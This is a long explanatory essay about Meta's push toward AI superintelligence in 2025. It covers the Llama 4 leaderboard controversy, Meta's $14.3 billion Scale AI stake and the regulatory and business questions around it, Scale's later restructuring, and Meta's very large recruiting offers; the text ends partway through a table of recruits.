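# The New York Times report of June 2025 on Mark Zuckerberg's superintelligence push and the Scale AI deal

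## Meta's AI setback in spring 2025 and the Times report on it

*In Pursuit of Godlike Technology, Mark Zuckerberg Amps Up the A.I. Race*, by the New York Times reporters Mike Isaac and Cade Metz, describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, tried to catch up with its rivals in artificial intelligence. It appeared on or shortly before 27 June 2025, when The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Spokane, Washington, reprinted it. Isaac and Metz argued that a disappointing model release in April had convinced Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that his company was falling behind. He responded, they wrote, by investing $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hiring its founder, Alexandr Wang, and offering researchers very large sums to join a new "superintelligence" lab. They also reported that other technology companies were making similar offers, and that insiders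 thought the market for AI talent had changed permanently whether or not Zuckerberg succeeded.

Almost everything in the article about events inside Meta comes from unnamed people, whom Isaac and Metz described as close to Zuckerberg or as having knowledge of a matter. They attributed several claims to two such people. Two named outsiders, Matt Murphy of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures and Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software startup Replit, explained why companies pay so much for researchers, but neither described events at Meta. A Meta spokesperson gave one statement, about the company's Llama models. OpenAI and Google declined to comment. Isaac and Metz credited Bloomberg and The Information with reporting some of the details first, and disclosed that the Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its news content in AI systems. Both companies deny the claims,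 and Meta is not a defendant. The outline of the story was already public. On 11 June Axios, in *Mark Zuckerberg's supersized AI ambitions* (2025), described Meta as lagging and its chief executive as "steaming", and had its own source for the plan to hire about 50 researchers.

Isaac and Metz used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI more powerful than the human brain. Fortune (2025) called the idea ill-defined and said it usually means a system that could surpass humanity's collective intelligence. Meta had Llama, a family of large language models. Such a model learns from a huge body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learns. Meta published Llama's weights, so anyone could download, run and adapt the models. Isaac and Metz called this "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact,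 since a developer can publish the weights and still keep the training data private.

After the first round of training, companies improve a model with material people have prepared. For instance, experts write example answers or compare two of the model's answers and mark the better one. This work is called data labelling, and it is Scale AI's business.

### Meta's AI teams before Llama 4

Meta's first AI lab, FAIR (now short for Fundamental AI Research), dates from 2013. That autumn, according to The New York Times' *Meta Is Building a Superintelligence Lab. What Is That?*, Zuckerberg tried to buy the startup DeepMind, lost it to Google, and decided to build his own lab. To run it, he chose Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of neural networks, the mathematical systems behind modern AI. LeCun told the Financial Times journalist Melissa Heikkilä, in *Computer scientist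 Yann LeCun*, that he had set three conditions: he would keep his university post, he would not move to California, and the lab would publish its results.

Other parts of the company used AI for narrower tasks, such as tagging friends in photos, ranking posts and finding fake accounts. Some executives thought anything more ambitious was a distraction. According to Fortune (2024), Jerome Pesenti, vice president of AI until the summer of 2022, dismissed artificial general intelligence, the goal of OpenAI and DeepMind, as "technobabble".

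OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The next year, Meta created a generative AI team under the executive Ahmad Al-Dahle to spread the technology through its products, and in January 2024 Zuckerberg brought that team and FAIR closer together. For a while, openness looked like an advantage. LeCun called Llama 2, which people could download and modify for free, a "watershed" for the industry.

By late 2024 Meta was struggling to match its rivals' chatbots that could listen and talk, and their "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Isaac and Metz wrote that this was partly because Meta had less experience with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method suits mathematics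 and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later traced the setback to Llama 3. He told Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that Meta had put all its future bets into that model and, without noticing, emptied its pipeline of longer-term research. Llama 4 therefore started behind on reasoning and other techniques that competitors had kept exploring. LeCun blamed the generative AI team. He told Heikkilä that, under pressure from Zuckerberg to move faster, the team stuck to what was "safe and proved" and left FAIR's newer ideas alone. LeCun was defending his own lab as he left the company, and Bosworth was explaining an old failure while promoting a new strategy, but their accounts are compatible, since in both the people building Llama 4 had too little new research to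 draw on.

DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, exposed the weakness. Isaac and Metz wrote that late in 2024 it released models that were "built upon Llama" but were more advanced and needed fewer resources. Meta's openness seemed to have helped a competitor overtake it. But "built upon Llama" is imprecise. DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Meta had never built a Llama model that way before April 2025, so V3 was not simply a Llama model with more training, whatever DeepSeek may have taken from Llama.

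### The Llama 4 release and the leaderboard

Zuckerberg had raised expectations himself. On Meta's earnings call in January 2025, he said that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). A few weeks before the release, according to the Times report, he publicly promised that the new model would be a "beast".

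On 5 April, Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, that was still in training. It described all three in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Maverick has 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time, and Meta wrote that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. Meta used reinforcement learning on Maverick, after discarding more than half of its training examples as too easy, but neither Scout nor Maverick was a reasoning model. Zuckerberg said later that month that a reasoning model was on the way.

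A benchmark is a standard test that lets people compare models. Most consist of fixed questions with known answers. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, works differently: a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. From millions of such votes the site estimates a score for each model, using a statistical method that also serves to rate players in sports and games. If model A has score R_A and model B has score R_B, the estimated chance that A wins a vote is

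1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 votes in 100. Developers took the ranking seriously because, as Willison told The Verge, in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), the other general benchmarks were worse.

Meta's announcement gave Maverick an LMArena score of 1417, which placed it second, above GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score came from what Meta called an "experimental chat version", listed on LMArena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Researchers who read the documentation closely found that Meta had optimised this version "for conversationality" and that it was not the model available for download.

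LMArena's operators responded within days, writing that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please human voters. They also changed their policies, although Meta had broken no explicit rule, and published more than 2,000 of the contests. In these, the experimental version gave longer replies, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena applied a statistical correction for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The site then tested the model that Meta had actually released, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

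The drop of thirty places looks worse than it was, since the scores of neighbouring models often differ very little. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of seven evaluations, the released Maverick scored 49 and later 50, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3 at 53. Scout and Maverick did poorly on long documents. Meta had advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), but in a test by the fiction site Fiction.live of how well models follow a long story, Scout got 15.6 percent right at 120,000 tokens and Maverick 28.1 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6 percent.

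In response to the LMArena complaint, Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had now released its open version for developers to adapt. Al-Dahle responded to a separate, more serious charge, that Meta had trained the models on the test questions, by writing that this was "simply not true". He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to hosting services that had not yet set up the models properly. None of the evidence that has come out since shows that Meta trained the models on test questions.

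In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 Meta models being tested privately on LMArena in March 2025 alone, or 43 including the site's separate image leaderboard. Every score contains some luck because it rests on a limited number of votes. They object that a company that enters many variants and publishes only the best score will therefore tend to publish a lucky one, even if all the variants are equally good. To test this, they entered the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between.

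Arena (formerly LMArena) disputed much of this. It pointed out that the margins of error on those two scores overlap, and that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for. It calculated that picking the best of 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. Several Cohere employees co-wrote the paper, and Cohere competes with Meta and enters its own models on the site, so both sides have a stake in the argument. I doubt the dispute matters much for Maverick. Arena defends private testing on the grounds that it helps companies find their best model, but this assumes that they then release that model, and Meta released a different one.

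In the interview with Heikkilä, published in January 2026, LeCun said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta had acknowledged, in fine print, using a special version only for LMArena. LeCun did not run the team that built Llama 4 and did not list the benchmarks, so the wider claim rests on his word. Still, he was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, and he described the same practice that Meta had acknowledged for LMArena.

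### What Zuckerberg knew

Isaac and Metz described this episode briefly and not quite accurately. They wrote that Meta had cited "its own testing benchmarks" and had designed them to make one of its models look better than it was. LMArena does not belong to Meta, which had customised the model it entered, not the benchmark. They also reported that the AI team had wanted the models to look good although they were performing worse than hoped. Citing two unnamed people, they added that nobody had briefed Zuckerberg on the "customized tests" and that he was upset when he found out.

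LeCun's interview supports one of the two claims, since he said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". But LeCun did not say whether Zuckerberg had known beforehand, and nobody has confirmed on the record that he had not. The claim that he had not known is also convenient for Zuckerberg, whose associates were among the article's sources. His public comments that April do not settle the question. Around the time of LlamaCon, Meta's developer conference on 29 April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg* that Maverick ranked only 35th on the leaderboard. Zuckerberg replied that such rankings are easy to game, that it had been "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" that came near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He sounded untroubled and said he was "pretty happy" with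 the first releases. By then the dispute was three weeks old, so he could have learned of the tuning from the news. But the opening summary of Meta's announcement on 5 April included the words "experimental chat version" next to the score, and Zuckerberg promoted the release that weekend in a video on Instagram. He may well not have known in advance, but he had little excuse for not knowing on the day of the release.

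According to the Times report, LlamaCon went badly. Many developers left underwhelmed, and the voice features were not ready. Zuckerberg himself told Patel that Meta was including its new conversational voice mode only as a demonstration, because it was "early". He began to discuss next steps privately in a WhatsApp group with Bosworth, Meta's head of product Chris Cox, and other executives.

Isaac and Metz wrote that Zuckerberg's solution was "to throw more bodies at the problem", and that the AI division grew to more than 1,000 people in 2025 from a few hundred two years earlier. The growth must have begun well before the April release, so it can only partly have been a response to that release. The expansion brought infighting and quarrels among managers. Some engineers burned out and left under the pressure of Zuckerberg's attention, which employees compared to the Eye of Sauron, the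 all-seeing villain of *The Lord of the Rings*. Executives also discussed investing less in Llama.

In May Zuckerberg sidelined Al-Dahle. LeCun recalls that Zuckerberg sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Zuckerberg has since given his reasons in milder terms, without mentioning leaderboards. He told the newsletter Sources, in *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, that Meta had not been on the trajectory it needed to reach the frontier, and that he decided to "take a step back and build a new lab".

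## The $14.3 billion Scale AI investment and what became of Scale

Zuckerberg began by buying a stake in Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang co-founded in 2016. The company labelled data for Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and others. Thousands of freelance contractors around the world did much of the work by hand.

Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* estimates that Scale's annualised revenue had reached $1.5 billion by the end of 2024. Annualised revenue projects a recent period's sales over twelve months, so a fast-growing company will have earned less than that in the year just ended. Google planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, more than an eighth of the annualised figure.

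### Two accounts of how the deal began

Isaac and Metz covered the origin of the deal in one sentence. They wrote that Zuckerberg and Wang had met through friends and were also connected through Elliot Schrage, a former Meta executive who had invested in Scale and was advising Wang. That sentence does not explain why Zuckerberg chose Wang.

Zuckerberg and Wang gave a longer account in *Muse Wonder* (2026), an episode of Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. Emma Witman retold it for Fortune in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026). In April 2025, soon after the Llama 4 release, Zuckerberg started asking people for advice. Wang was in a staff meeting when he got a WhatsApp message asking if he had time for a call. Zuckerberg remembers the call lasting about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

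The memo's first principle was "talent density", which in Zuckerberg's retelling meant that a lab does not need many people if they are exceptionally good. The second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was ready to rebuild the team and wanted someone who could find the best researchers and persuade them to leave their labs. He also said Wang had quietly impressed him for years.

The two accounts are compatible. Friends and Schrage introduced the two men, and the call and the memo later led to the job. Fortune had already reported in June 2025 that the pair began spending more time together that April, so the timing does not depend on the podcast. But the account of what the memo recommended relies on the memories of two men who were promoting a new model when they described it. Isaac and Metz wrote that Zuckerberg responded to Llama 4 by adding people, whereas in the podcast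 account Wang advised him to rely on fewer. Both can be true, since much of Meta's expansion came before the memo could have had any effect.

Isaac and Metz also wrote that Wang is well connected in the AI world but is not known for "deep technical expertise". They gave no source for this description of his reputation. Wang, then 28, had dropped out of MIT and built a company that organises human work on data, which takes different skills from designing and training a large model. The remark weighs less against his appointment because Zuckerberg has said that he needed a recruiter, and Scale's business had brought Wang into contact with most of the leading labs.

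### The price and how Meta booked it

Advice about talent density is a reason to hire Wang, but hardly a reason to buy almost half of his company. Meta did both on 12 June 2025. It paid about $15 billion in cash for a 49% stake without voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), at a valuation of more than $29 billion. Reuters gave the price as $14.8 billion and Isaac and Metz as $14.3 billion. The lowest of these figures fits the valuation best:

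14.3 / 0.49 ≈ 29.2

By the same calculation, a $14.8 billion investment would value Scale at about $30.2 billion. In the Reuters report *Meta's US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships*, Jody Godoy called the deal Meta's second-largest investment to date.

Scale said its employees and investors would share in the proceeds, so at least part of the money went to existing owners instead of into the business. Meta said the two companies would "deepen" their work on producing training data, which made Meta a bigger customer as well as a part-owner. Several of Wang's top executives went with him, but nearly all of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees stayed. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer and a former Uber Eats executive, became interim chief executive. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, though two people familiar with the arrangement told Godoy that his access to information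 would be limited.

Meta recorded a smaller investment than any of the reported prices. Its *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report for the three months to June, lists $13.79 billion "out of the total consideration" as a non-marketable equity investment, meaning shares not traded on an exchange. The note does not give the total. If it was $14.3 billion, Meta presumably paid about half a billion dollars for something other than shares.

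The method Meta chose also matters. Under US accounting rules, an investor with significant influence over a company normally records its share of that company's profits and losses. If Meta had done this, a loss of $100 million at Scale would have taken about $49 million off Meta's own pre-tax income. The rules presume significant influence when an investor holds at least 20% of the votes, and Meta's shares carry none. Meta wrote that it did not have significant influence over Scale's operations, and it used what accountants call the "measurement alternative":

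carrying value = initial cost + upward adjustments − downward adjustments and impairments

An adjustment follows when someone buys or sells the same or similar shares in the company and so reveals a price. An impairment follows when the investor concludes that its shares are worth less than the value in its books. Otherwise the investment stays at cost, and Scale's profits and losses do not touch Meta's income. For all of Meta's holdings under this method on 30 June 2025, the figures in millions of dollars were

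20,231 + 359 − 624 = 19,966,

and Scale made up more than two-thirds of the total.

Whether Meta has significant influence over Scale is a matter of judgement, since accountants consider board seats and business between the two companies as well as voting rights. One of Scale's directors works for Meta, and Meta is a major customer. But Meta's lack of voting rights strongly supports its position that it does not have significant influence.

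Meta had not written down the stake by 31 March 2026. Its cumulative impairments and downward adjustments were $624 million on that date, the same as at the end of 2024, before the deal. This is weak evidence of what Scale was worth by then, because the shares have no market price and, under this method, Meta decides whether they have lost value, subject to its auditors.

### Why Meta bought a minority stake

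An acqui-hire is a deal in which the buyer mainly wants a company's people. The law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the buyer takes key staff and intellectual property and leaves the company itself behind. One attraction is speed. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the US antitrust agencies of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. The Act covers purchases of voting shares above a certain value, whatever percentage of the company they represent. At this price, a 49% stake with votes would therefore have required a filing. Meta avoided the wait mainly because its shares carried no votes, rather than because it bought less than a majority.

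Scale also had a commercial reason to stay a separate company, since that gave it a better chance of keeping Meta's rivals as customers. Droege told customers that Scale remained committed to them.

Three deals from 2024 had a similar design. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) uses Microsoft's arrangement with the chatbot startup Inflection AI as its example. Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. It stayed legally independent, but much of its talent and technical capacity moved to Microsoft.

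| Buyer and startup | Date | What the buyer obtained | US inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | March 2024 | Use of its models and most of its staff, for about $650 million | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened one in 2024 and had taken no enforcement action by June 2025 |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | A licence to its technology, its co-founders and part of its team | Informal FTC inquiry; the deal closed without further action |
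| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | A licence to its technology and its co-founders | The Department of Justice was investigating in 2025 |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | A 49% non-voting stake, its chief executive and several other executives | None publicly known |

The Scale deal differs from the earlier ones in that Meta bought shares instead of paying for licences, and left almost the whole workforce in place. Scale also supplied Meta's competitors, which raised the worry that Meta could cut off a service they used or learn what they were working on. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, the main worry was that a rival developer would disappear.

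### The antitrust argument

In August 2025 a group of advocacy organisations wrote to the FTC asking it to investigate the deal (Public Knowledge, *FTC Letter on Meta Scale transaction*, 2025). In the version that Public Citizen published, they called the deal "a de facto vertical merger", meaning a merger between a company and its supplier, and argued that Meta had designed it to gain control of Scale without a mandatory review. Sumit Sharma of NextGen Competition, quoted in Axios' *FTC pushed to investigate Meta buying Scale AI* (2025), argued that the harm would extend beyond AI because the deal would strengthen Meta's dominance in social media and advertising.

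In February 2026, three Democratic US senators made a similar case to the FTC and the Justice Department (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). They cited a federal regulation that requires the agencies to disregard any device companies use to avoid notifying a merger, and to apply the law to the substance of the transaction. If that regulation applied here, Meta's lack of votes would not have excused it from filing. But the regulation applies only if the purpose was to avoid notification, and Meta could point to an ordinary business reason for leaving Scale independent.

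One argument for treating the deal as an investment is that Meta cannot vote on Scale's decisions and took few of its people. David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, told Godoy that taking a non-voting minority stake was smart and would give Meta "a lot of protection", though he thought the FTC might still want to review the agreement. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) noted that Meta was also far from dominant in AI. That makes it harder to show that the deal would reduce competition there.

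A deal that avoids a filing can still be illegal. According to the same Axios article, the agencies can investigate purchases that do not confer control, but they rarely have. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, bars share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. Section 8 restricts people from serving as directors or officers of two competing companies at once. Wang's two roles could raise a question under Section 8 only if Meta and Scale compete, and Meta was mostly Scale's customer.

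Meta had reason to be careful because in June 2025 it was awaiting judgment in the FTC's suit over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, in which the agency accused it of buying competitors to protect a monopoly. Meta won in the trial court. By August 2026, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*, the FTC was asking an appeals court to revive the case.

No regulator is publicly known to have examined the Scale deal, though the agencies often investigate in private. The FTC declined to comment in June 2025. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, speaking about the practice in general, said the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure they were not a way around merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). Three weeks later, Warren and colleagues wrote to the agencies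 and cited inquiries into the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals, but none into Scale.

### Scale after the deal

Scale's customers reacted faster than regulators. Reuters reported on 13 June 2025, the day after the announcement, that Google, Scale's largest customer, had decided to leave. OpenAI began winding down its work with Scale soon afterwards, according to Sacra. AI labs give companies like Scale unreleased outputs from their models, safety data, grading criteria and sometimes their plans. Scale said it was committed to protecting this material, and Meta, as a non-voting shareholder, had no automatic right to see it. But Google could take its work elsewhere and had little to gain by relying on Scale's promise.

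The senators treated these departures as part of the damage, but the departures also weaken the antitrust argument. Meta could hurt its rivals by controlling Scale only if those rivals depended on it, and the largest of them left within days. The deal did far more visible harm to Scale than to Google or OpenAI.

Besides Meta's stake, Scale faced a change in demand. It had grown by combining software with a very large pool of workers for general labelling tasks, but labs increasingly wanted smaller groups of verified experts, for example to test a model's reasoning. This helped Scale's competitors, which might have taken some of the lost work even without Meta's investment, though probably more slowly.

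On 16 July 2025 Scale cut 200 full-time employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. In a memo quoted in OODA Loop's *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*, Droege wrote that the data labelling business had hired too many people too quickly over the previous year, creating "too many layers". GovTech reported that Scale reorganised the generative AI division from 16 units into five teams, for code, languages, experts, experimental work and audio. Scale said it would hire in the parts of the company that served businesses and governments. Droege's explanation is plausible, because surplus layers of management take more than a month to build up, but Scale had hired those people to serve the kind of customers that were now leaving.

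By December 2025, Scale's contractors were complaining too. Five current and former contractors told Business Insider about what they called pay cuts, long unpaid preparation for new projects and less work, according to the extract in Briefly's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*. Investors had significantly lowered their valuations of Scale, and one compared the company to a "gutted fish". Five contractors are too few to represent a workforce of thousands, but losing large customers would reduce the work available.

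Scale had an interim chief executive for more than a year before it named Francis deSouza to the post on 30 July 2026. He started on 10 August. He had been chief operating officer of the cloud division at Google, whose AI work Scale had lost, and before that he ran the genomics firm Illumina. Cristian Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, saw the choice of an executive experienced in selling to businesses as a sign of Scale's direction. Scale now builds AI applications for other organisations, and Dina reported that this business was on course to overtake the data business within 18 months. DeSouza argued that companies see AI's potential "but they want help realising" it.

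Scale's other market is government agencies. In *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, published on Scale's website in November 2026, Hisham Mohamed of the company's public-sector business wrote that Scale could draw on "dozens of production deployments". He advised agencies to decide how much of the surrounding system to build or buy before choosing a model, since they can replace the model every few months. This is sales material, but it shows how far Scale has moved from earning its money by improving models, since it now tells customers that the model is the smallest part of the job.

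The old business shrank again in December 2026. Business Insider reported on 3 December that Scale was laying off staff from its frontier data team, which refines and evaluates models for the leading AI labs. Hamza Faisal (2026) summarised the report for the technology site Paktechstan in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*. Scale did not disclose the number of layoffs, but a person familiar with the matter put it at dozens. Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the company was still investing in frontier data and was restructuring the team to suit the changing needs of labs and businesses. Faisal named OpenAI and Google among the labs that the team serves. If that is current, OpenAI and Google had not left Scale entirely, or had come back for some of their work.

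Scale had recently signed the Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher as customers. It had about 1,300 full-time staff in mid-2026, roughly as many as after the layoffs of July 2025, so its hiring for business and government work had at most made up for departures elsewhere. According to Faisal, it was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue in 2026. Sacra's estimate for the end of 2024 was annualised and came from outside the company, but if it was roughly right, Scale could meet that target and still be selling less than before Meta invested.

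## The recruiting offers and the founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs

While Meta was arranging the Scale deal, Zuckerberg was also recruiting researchers himself. In late 2024, before the Llama 4 release, he began emailing researchers outside the company to ask whether they would like to join Meta, two people familiar with the outreach told Isaac and Metz. From May 2025 he sent more emails and text messages, and invited candidates to Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, California. He often met them in a glass conference room that employees call "the aquarium".

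Isaac and Metz wrote that in June Zuckerberg and his colleagues contacted more than 45 researchers at OpenAI alone. Some received formal offers, at least one as high as $100 million, and at least four accepted. Isaac and Metz cited two people with knowledge of the matter for the offers, but gave no separate source for the number of researchers contacted or the number who accepted.

The count of four was out of date almost immediately. On 26 June Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had opened OpenAI's Zurich office the year before, announced that they were leaving for Meta. A day later Meta signed Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, according to Gurman and Wagner (2025) of Bloomberg. By the end of the month at least ten OpenAI researchers had agreed to move. That is less than a quarter of the 45 people Meta contacted, but it is a poor measure of how attractive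 the offers were, because many of those people may never have received one.

### The $100 million figure

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the $100 million figure famous. In mid-June he told his brother Jack on the podcast Uncapped that Meta had made giant offers to "a lot of people on our team", with signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in pay each year. He said he was happy that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far.

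Employers usually pay a signing bonus in cash soon after an employee joins. In a large technology package, most of the value is normally stock that vests over several years, and an employee who leaves early gives up the unvested part. A package of $100 million over four years comes to $25 million a year, and its final value depends on the share price. Isaac and Metz did not specify whether the $100 million was a signing bonus or a total package, or how many years it covered.

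Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the market rate for top researchers was "kind of unprecedented" in his 20 years as a technology executive, and that Altman was making counteroffers. "Sam is just being dishonest here," he told employees at a company meeting on 26 June, according to a leak to The Verge quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*. He objected to the suggestion that Meta was offering such sums to everyone. He said that only a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium, and that the offer was "all these different things" rather than a sign-on bonus. He did not dispute the amount. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, noted that Bosworth avoided calling Altman a liar.

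Beyer wrote on X that the claim that he and his two colleagues were getting $100 million each was "fake news", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta* (2025). His denial applies only to the three of them. It does not contradict Altman because, as The Decoder pointed out, Altman had not been talking about the Zurich group in particular.

Both executives had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman was trying to keep his staff, and it helped him if the people who left seemed to have done so for money. Bosworth was speaking to thousands of Meta employees who earned a small fraction of these amounts and might reasonably have asked why. I think the evidence supports Bosworth on the form of the offers and Altman on their rough size. No recruit is publicly known to have received a $100 million signing bonus, but several later reports describe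 total packages well above that.

In July, Bloomberg reported that Meta had agreed to pay Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's foundation models, $200 million over several years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that this was more than Apple paid anyone except its chief executive, Tim Cook. The article describes Meta's packages as combining a signing bonus, salary and stock, so a signing bonus of some size was probably part of many offers.

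The best-documented terms are those of Matt Deitke, a young AI researcher. The New York Times reported that Meta would pay him $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). If he received the full $100 million in the first year, he would average $50 million a year over the other three. His first-year pay could come close to what Altman had described, although Deitke did not come from OpenAI.

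The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab who had previously worked at Facebook. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Axios, reported that the offer could be worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed the figure, and Tulloch did not accept that summer. Meta also disputed reports that it offered OpenAI recruits packages of up to $300 million over four years. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said people had misrepresented the company's pay "all over the place", but Meta has not published the terms of any of these contracts.

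These amounts were far above Meta's normal pay. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) put Meta's pay range for research scientists at $305,000 to $581,000 a year. Deitke's package, averaged over four years, is more than a hundred times the top of that range.

Meta could still afford it easily. It spent $12.9 billion on research and development in the second quarter of 2025, as Meta reported to its investors. Suppose it had paid each of the roughly 50 researchers Zuckerberg wanted $50 million a year, which is surely too high an average:

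50 × $50 million = $2.5 billion a year

That is about 5% of its research spending at that quarter's rate. Masad, the chief executive of Replit, told Isaac and Metz that some AI researchers are "1,000x engineers", and that hiring one is worth that much if that person can change the trajectory of a whole company. But a company has to pay before it knows which researcher will do so.

### Approaches to companies and founders

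Zuckerberg also tried to buy whole companies or hire the people who ran them. Meta discussed buying the AI search company Perplexity, two people familiar with the talks told Isaac and Metz, but no deal followed. Zuckerberg approached Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had left to run the startup Safe Superintelligence, but Sutskever declined. Isaac and Metz described the approach as an invitation to join Meta, while Fortune described it as an attempt to buy the startup.

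After Sutskever turned Zuckerberg down, Meta tried to recruit Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and his investment partner Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. Both men were still in talks when Isaac and Metz wrote their article, according to one person with knowledge of the discussions. A day or so later, Gurman and Wagner listed both among the people heading to Meta. Gross left for Meta within weeks of Sutskever's refusal.

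Like Wang, Friedman came to Meta through a circle of people who already knew one another. He had sat on an advisory group at Meta for a year. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, adds that he was a longtime investor in Scale and had co-hosted a Scale conference on AI security in Utah in 2023.

The two men also ran a venture capital fund, NFDG, with stakes in leading AI startups. Huang and Weinberg's *Meta in Talks to Hire AI Investors Friedman and Gross*, published in The Information, cited one person familiar with the discussions as saying that Meta was discussing a partial buyout of the fund, which was worth billions of dollars on paper. On 30 June Fortune wrote that Meta had "reportedly" invested billions in Friedman's firm to secure his move, but it gave no source. The sentence comes from a summary that Fortune drafted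 with the help of generative AI.

Meta's filing for that quarter contains an entry that would fit such a deal. By 30 June 2025 Meta had put $1.98 billion into variable interest entities, which are legal vehicles not controlled through ordinary voting shares. Meta wrote that it did not direct their main activities. The broader category that includes these holdings had stood at only $52 million six months earlier, so nearly all of the money was new. After the quarter ended, Meta made tender offers of up to $3.0 billion for more of the same vehicles. In a tender offer, a buyer invites existing holders to sell their interests, which is one way to buy out a fund's investors. The date and size are suggestive, but Meta did not name the vehicles, and no reliable report is known to connect them with NFDG.

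### The memo of 30 June 2025

In a memo to Meta's staff on 30 June, which Goldman obtained, Zuckerberg put all of the company's work on large AI models into one organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). It combined the product teams, FAIR and the foundations teams, which had built Llama, with a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Wang became head of MSL and Meta's first chief AI officer. Friedman was to lead MSL with him and take charge of AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg did not mention Gross in the memo.

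The name Meta Superintelligence Labs referred both to an organization of thousands of people, most of whom already worked at Meta, and to a new lab within it, later named TBD Lab. Zuckerberg called the new lab a "small talent-dense effort" and was still choosing its members.

Zuckerberg also introduced eleven researchers who had joined in the preceding weeks or were starting that day:

| Researcher | Came from | Earlier work, according to Zuckerberg |
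|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | Voice mode of GPT-4o; o4-mini |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | Image generation in GPT-4o |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | o1-mini, o3 and o4-mini; led a post-training group |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3 and GPT-4o; led the perception team |
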